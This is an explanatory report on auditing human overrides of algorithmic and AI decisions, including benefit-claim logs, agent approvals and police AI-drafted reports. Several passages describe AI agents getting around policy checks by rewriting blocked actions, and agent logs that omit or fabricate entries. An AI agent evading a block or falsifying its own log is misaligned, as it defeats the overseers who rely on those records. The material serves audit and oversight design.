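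For each person a manager hires, Hoffman and colleagues count one exception for every better-rated applicant who was not hired. They divide the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. If three green (top-rated), two yellow and one red (lowest-rated) applicants apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow, the yellow counts as two exceptions because two greens were not hired. Hiring the red and one yellow would have produced the maximum of seven exceptions, so the exception rate is 2/7, or 29 percent. The average rate in the study was 22 percent.

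Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. The median stay was 99 days, so the difference is about six days. That is small, but it still matters for firms that spent weeks training each new worker.

To test whether these managers had faced unusually weak green applicants, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and the firm hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 percent longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on. The managers do not seem to have been accepting shorter stays to get faster workers, because exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour in the firms that measured it.

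The data recorded hires but not job offers, which a better log would have included. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down therefore appeared to have overruled the test. The main result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to happen.

### Where human judgement helped

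In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. Staff decided whether to "screen in" the call, meaning send it for investigation. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, a flag appeared and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen the call out.

The county later found that a fault had been giving the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used the fault to test whether staff followed the score blindly. They compared 12,680 calls from before the tool was introduced with 10,946 from afterwards.

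Staff paid attention to the tool. The share of calls they screened in rose from 65 to 77 percent among calls that deserved a flag and fell from 61 to 49 percent among other calls. But they screened in more calls when the displayed score was too low than when similar cases had the correct score. Investigators were more likely to offer those families services or reopen an earlier case, which suggests that staff recognised real risk.

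Staff may have done less well with flags that appeared by mistake. They screened in a larger share of these calls than of comparable calls without a flag, and the investigations led to services less often. But there were only 41 such calls, and the difference in screening was not statistically significant by the study's standard. If the difference was real, the need for a supervisor's approval may have influenced staff more than the score did.

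The fault also wasn't random. It affected some families more than others, and calls with scores that were too low may have been riskier in ways the corrected score also missed. Fogliato and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as good evidence that staff did not follow the score blindly, but as weaker evidence about how much the score influenced them. Unlike many reviewers, staff had heard or read the caller's report and could still look up the family's correct records. The study was possible only because the researchers had both the score shown on the screen and the corrected score.

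The staff's discretion also kept racial differences smaller than the tool alone would have. Staff screened in 62 percent of calls involving Black children and 53 percent of other calls, the same 9-point gap as before the tool was introduced. If the county had investigated only the calls with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent, a gap of 15 points.

A more recent study, *Better Together?* (2025, in a version dated February 2026), avoided the faulty comparison by running a randomised trial with 4,681 cases. Child protection workers had access to an algorithm when deciding whom to investigate, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent. Workers moved investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions, and notes of their discussions suggest that the tool drew their attention to information it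 did not use. The researchers calculate that people and the algorithm combined would do better than the algorithm alone, but they could not test this directly because the agency did not let the algorithm decide cases by itself.

### Large and small adjustments

Sales forecasts are easier to judge than bail decisions because the company eventually finds out what it sold. An auditor can compare both the computer's forecast and the human-adjusted one with actual sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of them. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to improve it than raising it.

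*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports from the same research that staff adjusted 75 percent of forecasts on average, and 91 percent at a food manufacturer. At the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If staff had made only their downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. Downward adjustments clearly helped more than upward ones, but the gap may exaggerate the effect on the business because an average percentage error can depend heavily on a few products with low sales.

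More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. In one example, the computer forecasts 600 units, the forecaster raises this to 650, and the company sells 580, so the error grows from 3 to 12 percent. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They think large changes do better because staff need courage to make them and so make them only when they have good information. Forecasters seemed to make some of the small changes mainly to show that they were doing their job.

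Upward adjustments raised the retailer's average error from 32 to 65 percent, but the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover nearly any level of demand, which is naturally higher than expected sales. An auditor comparing a model's output with a human's edit in a log has to check that both are answers to the same question.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Overrides are much harder to judge in parole supervision than in sales forecasting, because supervision is meant to change what the parolee does, while a forecast barely affects sales.

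The US state of Georgia uses a tool that scores parolees from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cut-off. Parolees were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be arrested within three years when officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended. The likelihood of arrest did not clearly change when officers chose more lenient supervision. Powell works for the state agency that employs the officers.

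The lower arrest rate might mean that officers picked the right people. Or stricter supervision might reduce reoffending equally in everyone, in which case choosing people at random would have worked just as well. To tell these explanations apart, the state would have to assign stricter supervision at random and check whether it helps the people officers would have picked more than it helps others.

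The comparison could also be biased, because officers chose which parolees received an override. The paper says parolees were assigned to officers at random, but its main calculation compares parolees who received an override with those who didn't. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked riskier parolees for stricter supervision, so the real benefit is probably larger than it looks. These parolees did have more convictions for violence, but they were also older and had fewer previous felony arrests, which usually indicate lower risk, so the bias could go either way. The paper's tables are also inconsistent, with one listing 1,254 stricter and 941 more lenient overrides and the subtotals in another giving the reverse.

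If the finding on leniency holds up, the state could save officers' time without increasing crime. But the simplest version of the calculation does not rule out an increase in arrests of nearly 4 percentage points.

College advising raises the same problem. At Georgia State University, an early-warning system identified struggling students, and advisers decided what to do for them. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed the advisers' logs from a randomised trial with 1,037 students, 520 of whom received the special advising. Five advisers recorded 5,269 meetings, choosing from a list of 20 actions such as correcting a timetable or recommending career counselling.

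The researchers compared students who looked alike in the university's data to see whether the advisers' actions were still related to how the students later fared. If advisers knew nothing beyond the data and their actions had no effect, there should have been no relationship. They found one for five actions, and estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions could have drawn on information the algorithm lacked. Comments in the logs support this, because advisers often mentioned money troubles or personal circumstances.

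However, a relationship would also appear if advisers acted at random and the action itself helped. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't establish this kind of expertise. Their data also lacked the system's historical risk predictions, so they could compare the advisers' actions with the information an algorithm might have had, but not with what the system predicted. The trial raised graduation rates overall, but Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions to see significant benefits.

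### Edited text

There is much less evidence on whether people improve AI-drafted text. The studies of clinical notes and crisis counselling described earlier show what people changed, but not whether the changes were improvements.

The four combinations still apply, but to each statement rather than to the whole text. If a draft letter contains 40 statements, four of them wrong, an official might correct three errors, miss one and introduce another. The letter then has two errors instead of four. The auditor also has to count omissions, which appear in neither version.

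To compare the model's letter fairly with the human-edited version, an agency could give reviewers the evidence and both versions in random order, without saying which is which. Otherwise reviewers may assume that the human version is better. The agency would learn far more from comparing a sample of 200 letters this way than from the percentage of words changed in all of them, though the reviews would take a lot of time.

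### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because of their quality. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judges, cites an earlier assessment in which more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. It also reports that laboratory experiments found only modest effects. In one, people changed their prediction in 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's. The better field studies also disagree, partly because of the kind of work being studied.

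People can improve on a model's decisions when they use relevant information that the model doesn't. The Allegheny staff had the call and the family's correct records. In the bail study, the better judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges had the same reports but put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They did not override the algorithm more often than the better judges, so override rates could not have been used to distinguish the two groups.

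Extra information can also mislead. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the bail study by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that weaker judges became less likely to release other defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. At its largest, the drop in their release rate was about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such pattern.

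In two studies, judges' decisions also shifted because of incentives that had little to do with the risk posed by the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to their old habits. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 50 percent in borderline cases. Albright argues that this happens because a recommendation protects a judge's reputation if the defendant goes on to commit a crime.

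The forecasting research suggests that the size of a change can help indicate whether it improved the forecast, because people are more careful with large changes. This may not hold for yes-or-no decisions. A benefits agency could test it by checking whether overrides of scores far from the cut-off are right more often than overrides of scores close to it.

Feedback probably helps people learn which of their hunches to trust, but only if they receive it and look at it. Bail judges never find out which of the people they detained would have behaved well. Many forecasters were too optimistic even though they found out what the company sold. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69 percent of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Forecasters who can't remember why they changed a figure will have trouble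 learning from the result. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reason for every adjustment and reviewing large errors without assigning blame.

### Training models on overrides

If people sometimes know better than the model, it seems natural to train the model on their corrections. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for software that recommends treatments. Developers already train language models on people's choices between two answers, and an override resembles such a choice, made by an expert with a real patient. The authors, who work at the health company Altitude, have not yet published results.

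They give an example in which three clinicians receive the same recommendation, to start a heart failure patient on a certain type of drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner agrees with the evidence but has never started anyone on the drug, so she refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts because she accepts 95 percent of recommendations. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, but only the experienced doctor's decision is good evidence of whether the drug is right for the patient.

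Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types, each of which calls for a different response:

- Context: the clinician knows something about the patient that the model doesn't, so the model needs better inputs.
- Judgement: the clinician has the same information and disagrees, so the recommendation itself may need to change.
- Workflow: the clinician agrees but has no time today, so developers should leave the case out of the training data.
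- Protocol: a rule of the clinic prevents the treatment, so the model needs to take the rule into account.
- Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the treatment, so the clinician needs support.

The override on claim DB-20417 belongs under context, because the model never had the physiotherapist's letter.

The proposal also gives more weight to capable clinicians. In simplified form,

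probability of preferring the alternative = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much better the alternative really is and β rises with the clinician's capability. If d is 1 and β is 3, the clinician will prefer the better option 95 percent of the time, so the choice is strong evidence. If β is 0.2, the figure is 55 percent, and the choice is little better than a coin toss. Without this adjustment, a model could learn to stop recommending a good treatment. Singh and colleagues imagine 35 of 50 primary care doctors overriding the heart failure drug because they are unsure how to start it. The model would conclude that the drug was a poor choice, when it reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26 percent.

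The method has to infer both the type of override and the clinician's capability, since clinicians record neither. It could therefore mistake an excellent doctor who often disagrees with the model for an incapable one. The paper also lets the value of a treatment depend on how the clinic is paid. It favors clinics whose payment depends on patients' health, but the same mathematics would let a model recommend different care for two identical patients because their clinics are paid differently. The system later records how each patient fares, but it has no record of how the patient would have fared on the treatment the clinician rejected.

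In the invented benefits case, 30 of the 80 overrides were wrong, or 37.5 percent. If the agency took human decisions as correct and fed the overrides into its model, it would include those 30 errors. Adding the acceptances would bring in 50 more errors, which the model had made and nobody had noticed.

A safer approach would be to have specialists recheck the claims blind, as in the error counts described earlier, and train the model on their answers. Rechecking all 80 overrides would keep the 30 bad ones out of the training data, to the extent that the specialists are right. Also rechecking a random 200 of the 920 acceptances would find about 11 of the 50 errors that officials let through. The model could not learn to correct these errors from overrides alone.

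## How does an auditor reconstruct a disputed decision from the log?

Suppose that in March 2028 a new manager notices that the model recommended refusing claim DB-20417. The manager concludes that the award was a mistake and asks the claimant to repay two years of benefit at £90 a week, a total of £9,360. The claimant appeals, and the tribunal asks an auditor to establish what happened on 12 March 2026. By now the agency has replaced the model twice, official 218 has left, and the case file contains two more years of medical letters.

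The auditor has to find out how the official reached the decision, and the tribunal judges whether it was right. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) also separates these questions, and defines a record as sufficient if it is true and a reader can use it to explain the decision, see how far the decision applies, work through it again and challenge it. A sufficient record of a wrong decision is especially useful because it lets a reviewer find the error.

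### Working through the entry

The auditor starts by recalculating the hash chain and comparing the result with the fingerprint that the ombudsman received on the evening of the decision. If they match, nobody has altered the entries since then. Without the ombudsman's copy, the auditor can't rule out that someone rewrote the entire log.

An unaltered log can still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented company whose AI agent has a signed log that passes every integrity check but contains only three emails, while the company's mail gateway recorded four. The paper also cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28. The auditor therefore needs a record that the benefits system did not write, such as a list of letters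 from the company that prints and posts them. If the printer posted two letters on this claim and the log contains one, the log is missing a letter.

Next, the auditor looks up the model version and the inputs. The entry lists claims model 3.2, and the snapshot from 09:14 shows that the model did not have the physiotherapist's letter. If the agency had kept only fingerprints of the inputs, the auditor would have to find the documents and check each one against its fingerprint. Without any snapshot, the auditor would have to guess which letters in the 2028 file the model had received.

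The manager is right on one point, since the original output shows that the official went against the model. If the agency had kept only the award letter, nobody could tell whether the official had overruled or followed the model.

The auditor then finds out what the official's screen showed. It showed no score, so the manager can't fairly accuse the official of ignoring a high one.

Working out afterwards what someone saw is hard. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, wanted to know how many messages were in doctors' inboxes when a medication warning arrived. They had to collect every message each doctor had received in the previous year and remove those the doctor had already dealt with. The resulting count didn't show what the screen looked like.

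*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing the evidence the reviewer saw, along with the version of the software that displayed it, so that an auditor can bring up the same screen. This record would still leave out anything the reviewer learned from a phone call or a paper file.

The physiotherapist's letter was scanned at 11:30, between the model's run and the official's review, which fits the official's reason. A scan time of 15:00 would have cast serious doubt on that reason. The auditor should also check when the official wrote the reason. Brandes points out that a reader can't tell a reason written later from a rationalisation, even if the reason is accurate, and suggests flagging any record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

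An auditor can misread the sequence if attempts are missing from the log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and then gets a person's approval. An auditor who saw only the approved email could not tell whether the agent had simply followed the rules or had found a way around the block. Similarly, official 218 might have asked for several drafts. Numbering the attempts helps because a gap in the numbers shows that one is missing.

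The auditor then matches each change to a person with the authority to make it. The auditor has to look up the number 218 in the staff records of March 2026, since the agency may have given it to someone else after the official left. The entry describes the official as "authorised to decide disability claims" but doesn't state any limits on that authority.

Finally, the auditor compares the last logged version with the letter the claimant received. A scan of the paper letter will not have the same fingerprint as the original file, so the auditor has to compare the words or ask the printing company for its copy. If the posted letter gives a different weekly amount, the change happened after the last logged version, and the auditor cannot tell from the log who or what made it. If the agency logged the text before adding its standard paragraphs, the auditor also needs template 8 to tell routine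 additions from unexplained ones.

If the entry passes every check, the official overrode the model because of a letter the model never received. That removes the manager's main reason for calling the award a mistake, although the letter could still be wrong.

### Why running the model again is not enough

An agency that failed to save the draft may be unable to produce it again from the same inputs, because the model may no longer be available. OpenAI stops accepting requests for a model through its standard interface after the model's shutdown date. *Clarification needed*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the GPT-5 version dated 7 August 2025 for shutdown on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired model fail and that the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. That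 notice gives an agency time to switch models, but it doesn't help if a decision is disputed two years later.

Even if the model is still available, rerunning it may give a different answer. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke ran the same setup five times on one day, with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. Two runs disagreed on 2.78 percent of the labels on average, and 65 questions (5.42 percent) changed label at least once. At that rate, an auditor who reran 36 unaltered decisions would expect one not to match, and might wrongly accuse someone of altering it.

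A whole letter can vary in many more ways than a single label. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24 percent of repeated runs at temperature zero, and a small Llama model did so in about 9 percent. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run gave a new answer. These are older models, so the rates may not apply to current ones. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing safety hazards, warns that fixing the temperature and the random seed does not guarantee identical output across suppliers.

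In the study of parliamentary questions, Yorke tested 17 configurations in April 2026. The raw outputs were lost along with the cloud environment that stored them, and the extracted labels and scores survived for only eight configurations. The repeat runs took place about five months later, so comparing them with the April results could not separate the effect of the configuration from changes in the model over time.

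A matching rerun also doesn't prove that the original was the same, or show that either answer was right. On 191 of the questions, all eight configurations agreed with one another but disagreed with the human coders.

Rerunning the model does have some uses. If the agency built its own scoring model with an ordinary formula and saved both the model and the inputs, a rerun should give 0.71 again. A result of 0.58 would mean that something in the log is wrong or missing. With a generative model, the auditor could run the saved inputs a hundred times to see how often it recommends refusal, but this wouldn't show which draft the official saw.

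An auditor can sometimes check a decision without running any software. *Brain API* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, saves the options the software considered and whether each complied with policy, so that an auditor can work out which one it should have chosen. The saved record contained the answers to all six questions in a test, compared with two for an ordinary log, but the system's designers chose the questions themselves.

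### Reviewing many cases

An auditor needs a random sample of decisions to judge whether officials usually override the model for good reasons. A single reconstruction can't show this, and complaints are a poor guide because people rarely complain about an award they should not have received.

Overrides are fairly rare, so it makes sense to sample them separately. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims, 800 of them by override. The auditor reviews 200 overrides and finds 30 wrong decisions (15 percent), then reviews 200 of the other claims and finds 10 (5 percent). Adding the samples together gives 40 errors in 400, or 10 percent, which is far too high because half the sample consists of overrides. Weighting each rate by its real share of claims gives

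0.08 × 15% + 0.92 × 5% = 5.8%

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, reviewed a weighted sample of decisions that medical AI systems made as a case unfolded. Three people with clinical backgrounds scored each decision independently, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. The reviewers knew the patient's final diagnosis but had to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. Benefit reviewers need the same rule, because an award can look careless to someone who has read a later letter about the claimant's recovery.

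The medical review also found that 55.2 percent of the hospital cases with an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Chen and colleagues studied AI decisions rather than human changes to them, but the result is a good reason to review whole cases, not just their outcomes.

The auditor might also compare officials. Suppose 40 officials each receive 50 recommendations to refuse, with a rota giving everyone a similar mix of claims. Together they override 160 of the 2,000 recommendations, which is 8 percent, or four each on average. Official 218 overrode nine, more than twice the average. If every official had the same 8 percent chance of overriding each recommendation, the probability that a particular official would override nine or more is

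1 − Σ C(50, k) × 0.08^k × 0.92^(50−k) = 0.0167

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 8 and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k claims out of 50. A probability of 1.7 percent looks like strong evidence that this official is different. However, the auditor singled out official 218 because the number was high. The probability that at least one of the 40 officials would reach nine is

1 − 0.9833^40 = 0.49

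Even if all the officials in an office behaved identically, there would be almost an even chance that one of them would stand out this much. The auditor should therefore look at new claims before drawing any conclusion. If the official overrode 36 of the next 200, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than 1 in 100,000. Even then, specialists would have to recheck the claims to find out whether official 218 or the rest of the office made better decisions.

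Small groups of claimants cause the same difficulty. Suppose officials overrode 2 of 40 refusals for people who needed an interpreter (5 percent) and 158 of 1,960 for everyone else (8 percent). If officials treated everyone alike, a group of 40 would still have two or fewer overrides 37 percent of the time, so the gap could be due to chance. But 40 cases are also too few to rule out a real disadvantage. Several years of records might settle the question.

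Clusters by date are often easier to explain because the log also records possible causes. If overrides double in the week after the agency installs a new version of the model, the new version is the first possible cause to check. If the version and the cut-off stayed the same, the auditor might look for a new instruction to staff or a delay in scanning the post. An auditor who checks 20 groups over 52 weeks will find some odd patterns by chance, so an odd pattern is only a reason to reconstruct some of the cases behind it.

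### Was the override authorised?

The manager also cites the agency's 2028 rules, which require a supervisor to countersign any override of a refusal scored at 0.70 or above. Claim DB-20417 scored 0.71, and the log contains no countersignature.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can comply with a duty to keep logs and still fail to settle a question like this. The argument covers yes-or-no findings about particular events, not broad judgements such as whether a system is fair. To support a finding, the record must classify events in the legal rule's terms and contain the relation that the answer depends on, such as whether someone's authority was valid when they used it. A log that lacks either may raise a suspicion but can't establish the finding, however well the agency protects it from tampering.

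In one of Janssen's examples, one agent reads confidential documents about a deal, and another sends messages to a trading desk. The organisation allows both actions, but the barrier between the two is breached if information from the documents reaches the messages. A list of permitted actions does not show whether that happened.

The finding that official 218's override was authorised depends on four facts.

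| Fact the finding depends on | What the entry contains | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The change was an override | Refusal before, award after | Nothing |
| Who made the change | Official 218 | The sign-in and staff records for that day |
| The official had authority at 14:13 on 12 March 2026 | "Authorised to decide disability claims" | The written delegation, its limits and any withdrawal |
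| The change complied with the rules in force | Nothing about the rules | A dated copy of the override rules and, if they required one, the countersignature |

If the countersignature rule took effect in June 2026, the manager has applied the wrong version. If it was already in force in March, the missing countersignature matters, but the auditor must first check that the agency still has all the countersignatures from that period. Zhao gives the example of an email that needed prior approval, where the company lost that hour's approval records while moving its storage. The approval may have existed, so the auditor should report that the question is undecidable and name the missing record, rather than report a violation.

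If a rule depends on even one field that the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether anyone followed the rule, no matter how many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove this, though they admit that the result isn't deep.

The same objection applies to Janssen's criterion, since no record can establish a fact it omits. The report also accepts that the criterion may be trivial if existing records already contain what it requires. A planned experiment would give three panels of experts the same cases with different amounts of information, but it has not yet taken place. For now, the argument is most useful as advice to designers, who should write down the questions people are likely to ask and check that the log has a place for each fact needed to answer them.

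The real records that Brandes examined suggest that the problem occurs in practice. Of 25 published explanations from online platforms that had restricted content or accounts, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the platform's rule. A language model graded the explanations, and Brandes checked the grades.

Automatic checks don't reliably find such gaps. Brandes also made 164 faulty versions of three invented records and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected all 51 versions that were missing a required section and accepted the other 113, including some with blank answers. It would also accept a complete record that was false.

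### Approving one step of an agent's run

An AI agent may take dozens of steps on a claim and stop for approval only once. In the earlier variant of claim DB-20417, the agent proposes to close the case, stop an interim payment and post a refusal letter. An auditor cannot tell from the entry "official 218 approved, 10:05" which of these actions the official approved, or which version of the letter.

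At Zhao's invented company, a person must approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. A separate authorisation server records the approval, including the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. For one email, the records of the agent, the server and the mail gateway all match, so the email complied with the policy. Another email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no approval. The confirmation shows only that the agent's software recorded a click under the user's account. If the server's records are complete, this email broke the policy.

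An approval therefore has to identify the exact action. An early draft of *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, accepted an approval record alone. The protocol now requires three linked records, which tie the approval to the request and to the decision that the person approved. For the benefits agent, the approval would need to specify the case, the payment and its amount, and the fingerprint of the letter.

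Bindschaedler and colleagues go further by having software check the approval before the agent can act. A separate program holds the credential for the irreversible action and uses it only if the approval matches the action, the steps that led to it and the version of the rules. If the reviewer edits a text, the approval contains fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result, and the program will send only the result. They tested the design on approvals reconstructed from 271,035 public records of code review, translation and writing assistance, not in live use. The protection fails if the agent can reach the credential itself.

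The approval can also go out of date. Suppose the agent proposes refusal at 09:14, the official approves it at 10:05, the physiotherapist's letter arrives at 11:30 and the agent acts at noon. The official then approved the refusal without the most important evidence. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes approvals that work only once and lapse if the circumstances change. For example, if someone approves the payment of an invoice and the organisation then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer covers the payment. A benefits agency could adopt a similar rule for new evidence, and its log would then need to record what the file contained when the official approved and when the agent acted.

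A step can look harmless until someone reads it with the steps before it. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an agent proposes to send a file to an approved auditor, but it built the file from raw invoice data, which the user's original instruction may not allow. The paper's proposed approval screen shows that instruction, the file's history and the pending transfer together, with a sentence connecting them. If the log keeps a copy of the screen, an auditor can later tell that the reviewer had the relevant facts available.

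Long runs often involve several agents, and an agent may receive its task from another agent rather than a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires the record to name the person whose authority started the work, everyone and everything that passed it on, and the limits added along the way. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record that links a finished result to every session that contributed to it, the accountable owner, and any human reviewer. An auditor could use it to trace a disputed letter back to those sessions and people. Kainan and Hershman work for the software company JFrog and do not report any use of the system in practice.

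People who are asked to approve every step can start clicking out of habit, as happens with drug alerts. Zhao suggests letting a person approve a defined batch, such as several named documents for one recipient. An auditor can still check the approved batch against what the agent sent.

The claimant also needs a way to challenge the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described activity records, 6 clearly described where a person or a check could intervene, and only 1 clearly described a way to contest an action. The sample was not representative, and real systems may have controls that these documents leave out. But someone who receives a refusal letter may not know that an agent sent it or which log entry to ask for. Printing a reference number for the action on the letter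 would help the claimant challenge it and the auditor find the log entry.

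## What happens when the AI's first draft is not kept, as with police reports?

For more than a year, many police departments in the United States used a program designed to discard the AI's first draft of a report. California then passed a law requiring departments to keep that draft, and a court officer in Arizona has since questioned arrest reports because nobody could tell him which parts AI had written.

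Police reports are often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, explains that prosecutors rely on them to decide on charges, and judges rely on them to decide whether to detain someone. Minor cases may get little further investigation.

The program is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells Tasers and body cameras. It transcribes the sound from an officer's body camera, and a variant of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a draft narrative, which is the model output here. Because the program works from speech, it misses anything nobody said aloud, such as a gesture. It leaves bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. The officer corrects the draft, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it, and files the signed report as the final version.

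### What Draft One kept in 2025

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One, based on the company's manuals and on records EFF had requested from police departments. It found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor the officer's edits. Officers copied the text into their department's records system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window.

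At a recorded discussion of Draft One, someone asked an Axon product manager whether one could tell afterwards which parts of a report the AI had suggested. He replied that the company deliberately did not store the original draft, because it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers and our attorney's offices". A stored draft is a record that a defence lawyer or a journalist can ask for. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025) gives a different reason, to avoid leaving reports outside the department's own records system. Stray copies of police reports are a privacy risk, but Axon could have avoided them by sending the draft to that system along with the report.

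Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. EFF answered that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors. If an officer files a report that a man "made a threatening gesture", a court may want to know whether the officer saw the gesture or the software inferred it from the audio, but without the draft, the only evidence is the officer's memory.

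Draft One's audit log recorded that an officer had requested a draft, that the officer had signed the statement, and that someone had changed the program's settings. A supervisor could therefore prove that an officer had used the software on a case, but not what the software had written.

Police departments could have trouble even finding the reports written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list theirs. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one". In Frederick, Colorado, an Axon representative first told the police that there was no filter for such reports, then exported the list from Axon's own data. EFF concluded that departments had no way to export a list of the officers using the software. This conclusion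 may already have been out of date, since Axon's guide from May 2025 includes a usage report among its new features.

### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It added section 13663 to the California Penal Code, which makes four main demands when an officer uses AI to write all or part of a report:

- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
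- For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video and audio used to create the report.
- The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

The law defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". It also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, which presumably stops a lawyer from treating the AI's mistake as something the officer said.

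The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) was much stronger when it was introduced in February, and would have required something close to a full change-tracking log.

| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts to keep | Every draft before the final report, in a form that allows ready access | The first draft |
| Changes to keep | All changes by the person preparing the report | None |
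| People the audit trail must identify | Whoever used the AI and whoever changed the report | Whoever used the AI |
| Who maintains the audit trail | The software | The police agency |
| Officer's signature | Not required | Required |

Police groups opposed the bill. Brian Marvel, president of the Peace Officers Research Association of California, told KVPR for *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) that keeping and labelling every version would have put a heavy burden on short-staffed departments and created broad liability. Storage can't have been much of that burden, because a hundred versions of a report take up less space than a few seconds of body-camera video. Liability is a more serious concern because defence lawyers could ask about every saved version, though letting them ask is also the reason to keep the versions.

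Some summaries still describe the stronger bill. The law firm LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) tells public agencies that they must retain all drafts and that the audit trail must identify who made edits. Neither requirement is in the enacted text. KVPR reported that the disclosure must appear at the bottom of every page, but the law also allows it in the body of the report. A department that followed LCW's summary would keep better records than the law requires, but a defence lawyer who relied on it might ask for an edit log that the department did not have to keep.

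The enacted section leaves other gaps. It requires agencies to keep the first draft but sets no penalty if they don't. It also gives nobody a right to see the draft, so a defendant has to rely on the general rules about evidence. Its definition of AI covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so a report that a general chatbot writes from an officer's typed notes may well fall outside the law.

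The Independent's *Judge's footnote on immigration agents using AI raises accuracy and privacy concerns* describes how, in a Chicago case in November 2025, the federal judge Sara Ellis criticised immigration agents for using ChatGPT to write use-of-force reports. One agent had given it a brief sentence and several images, which Ellis knew only because a body camera had filmed it. California's law would not have applied, because it covers state and local agencies and these agents were federal.

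### Utah and other states

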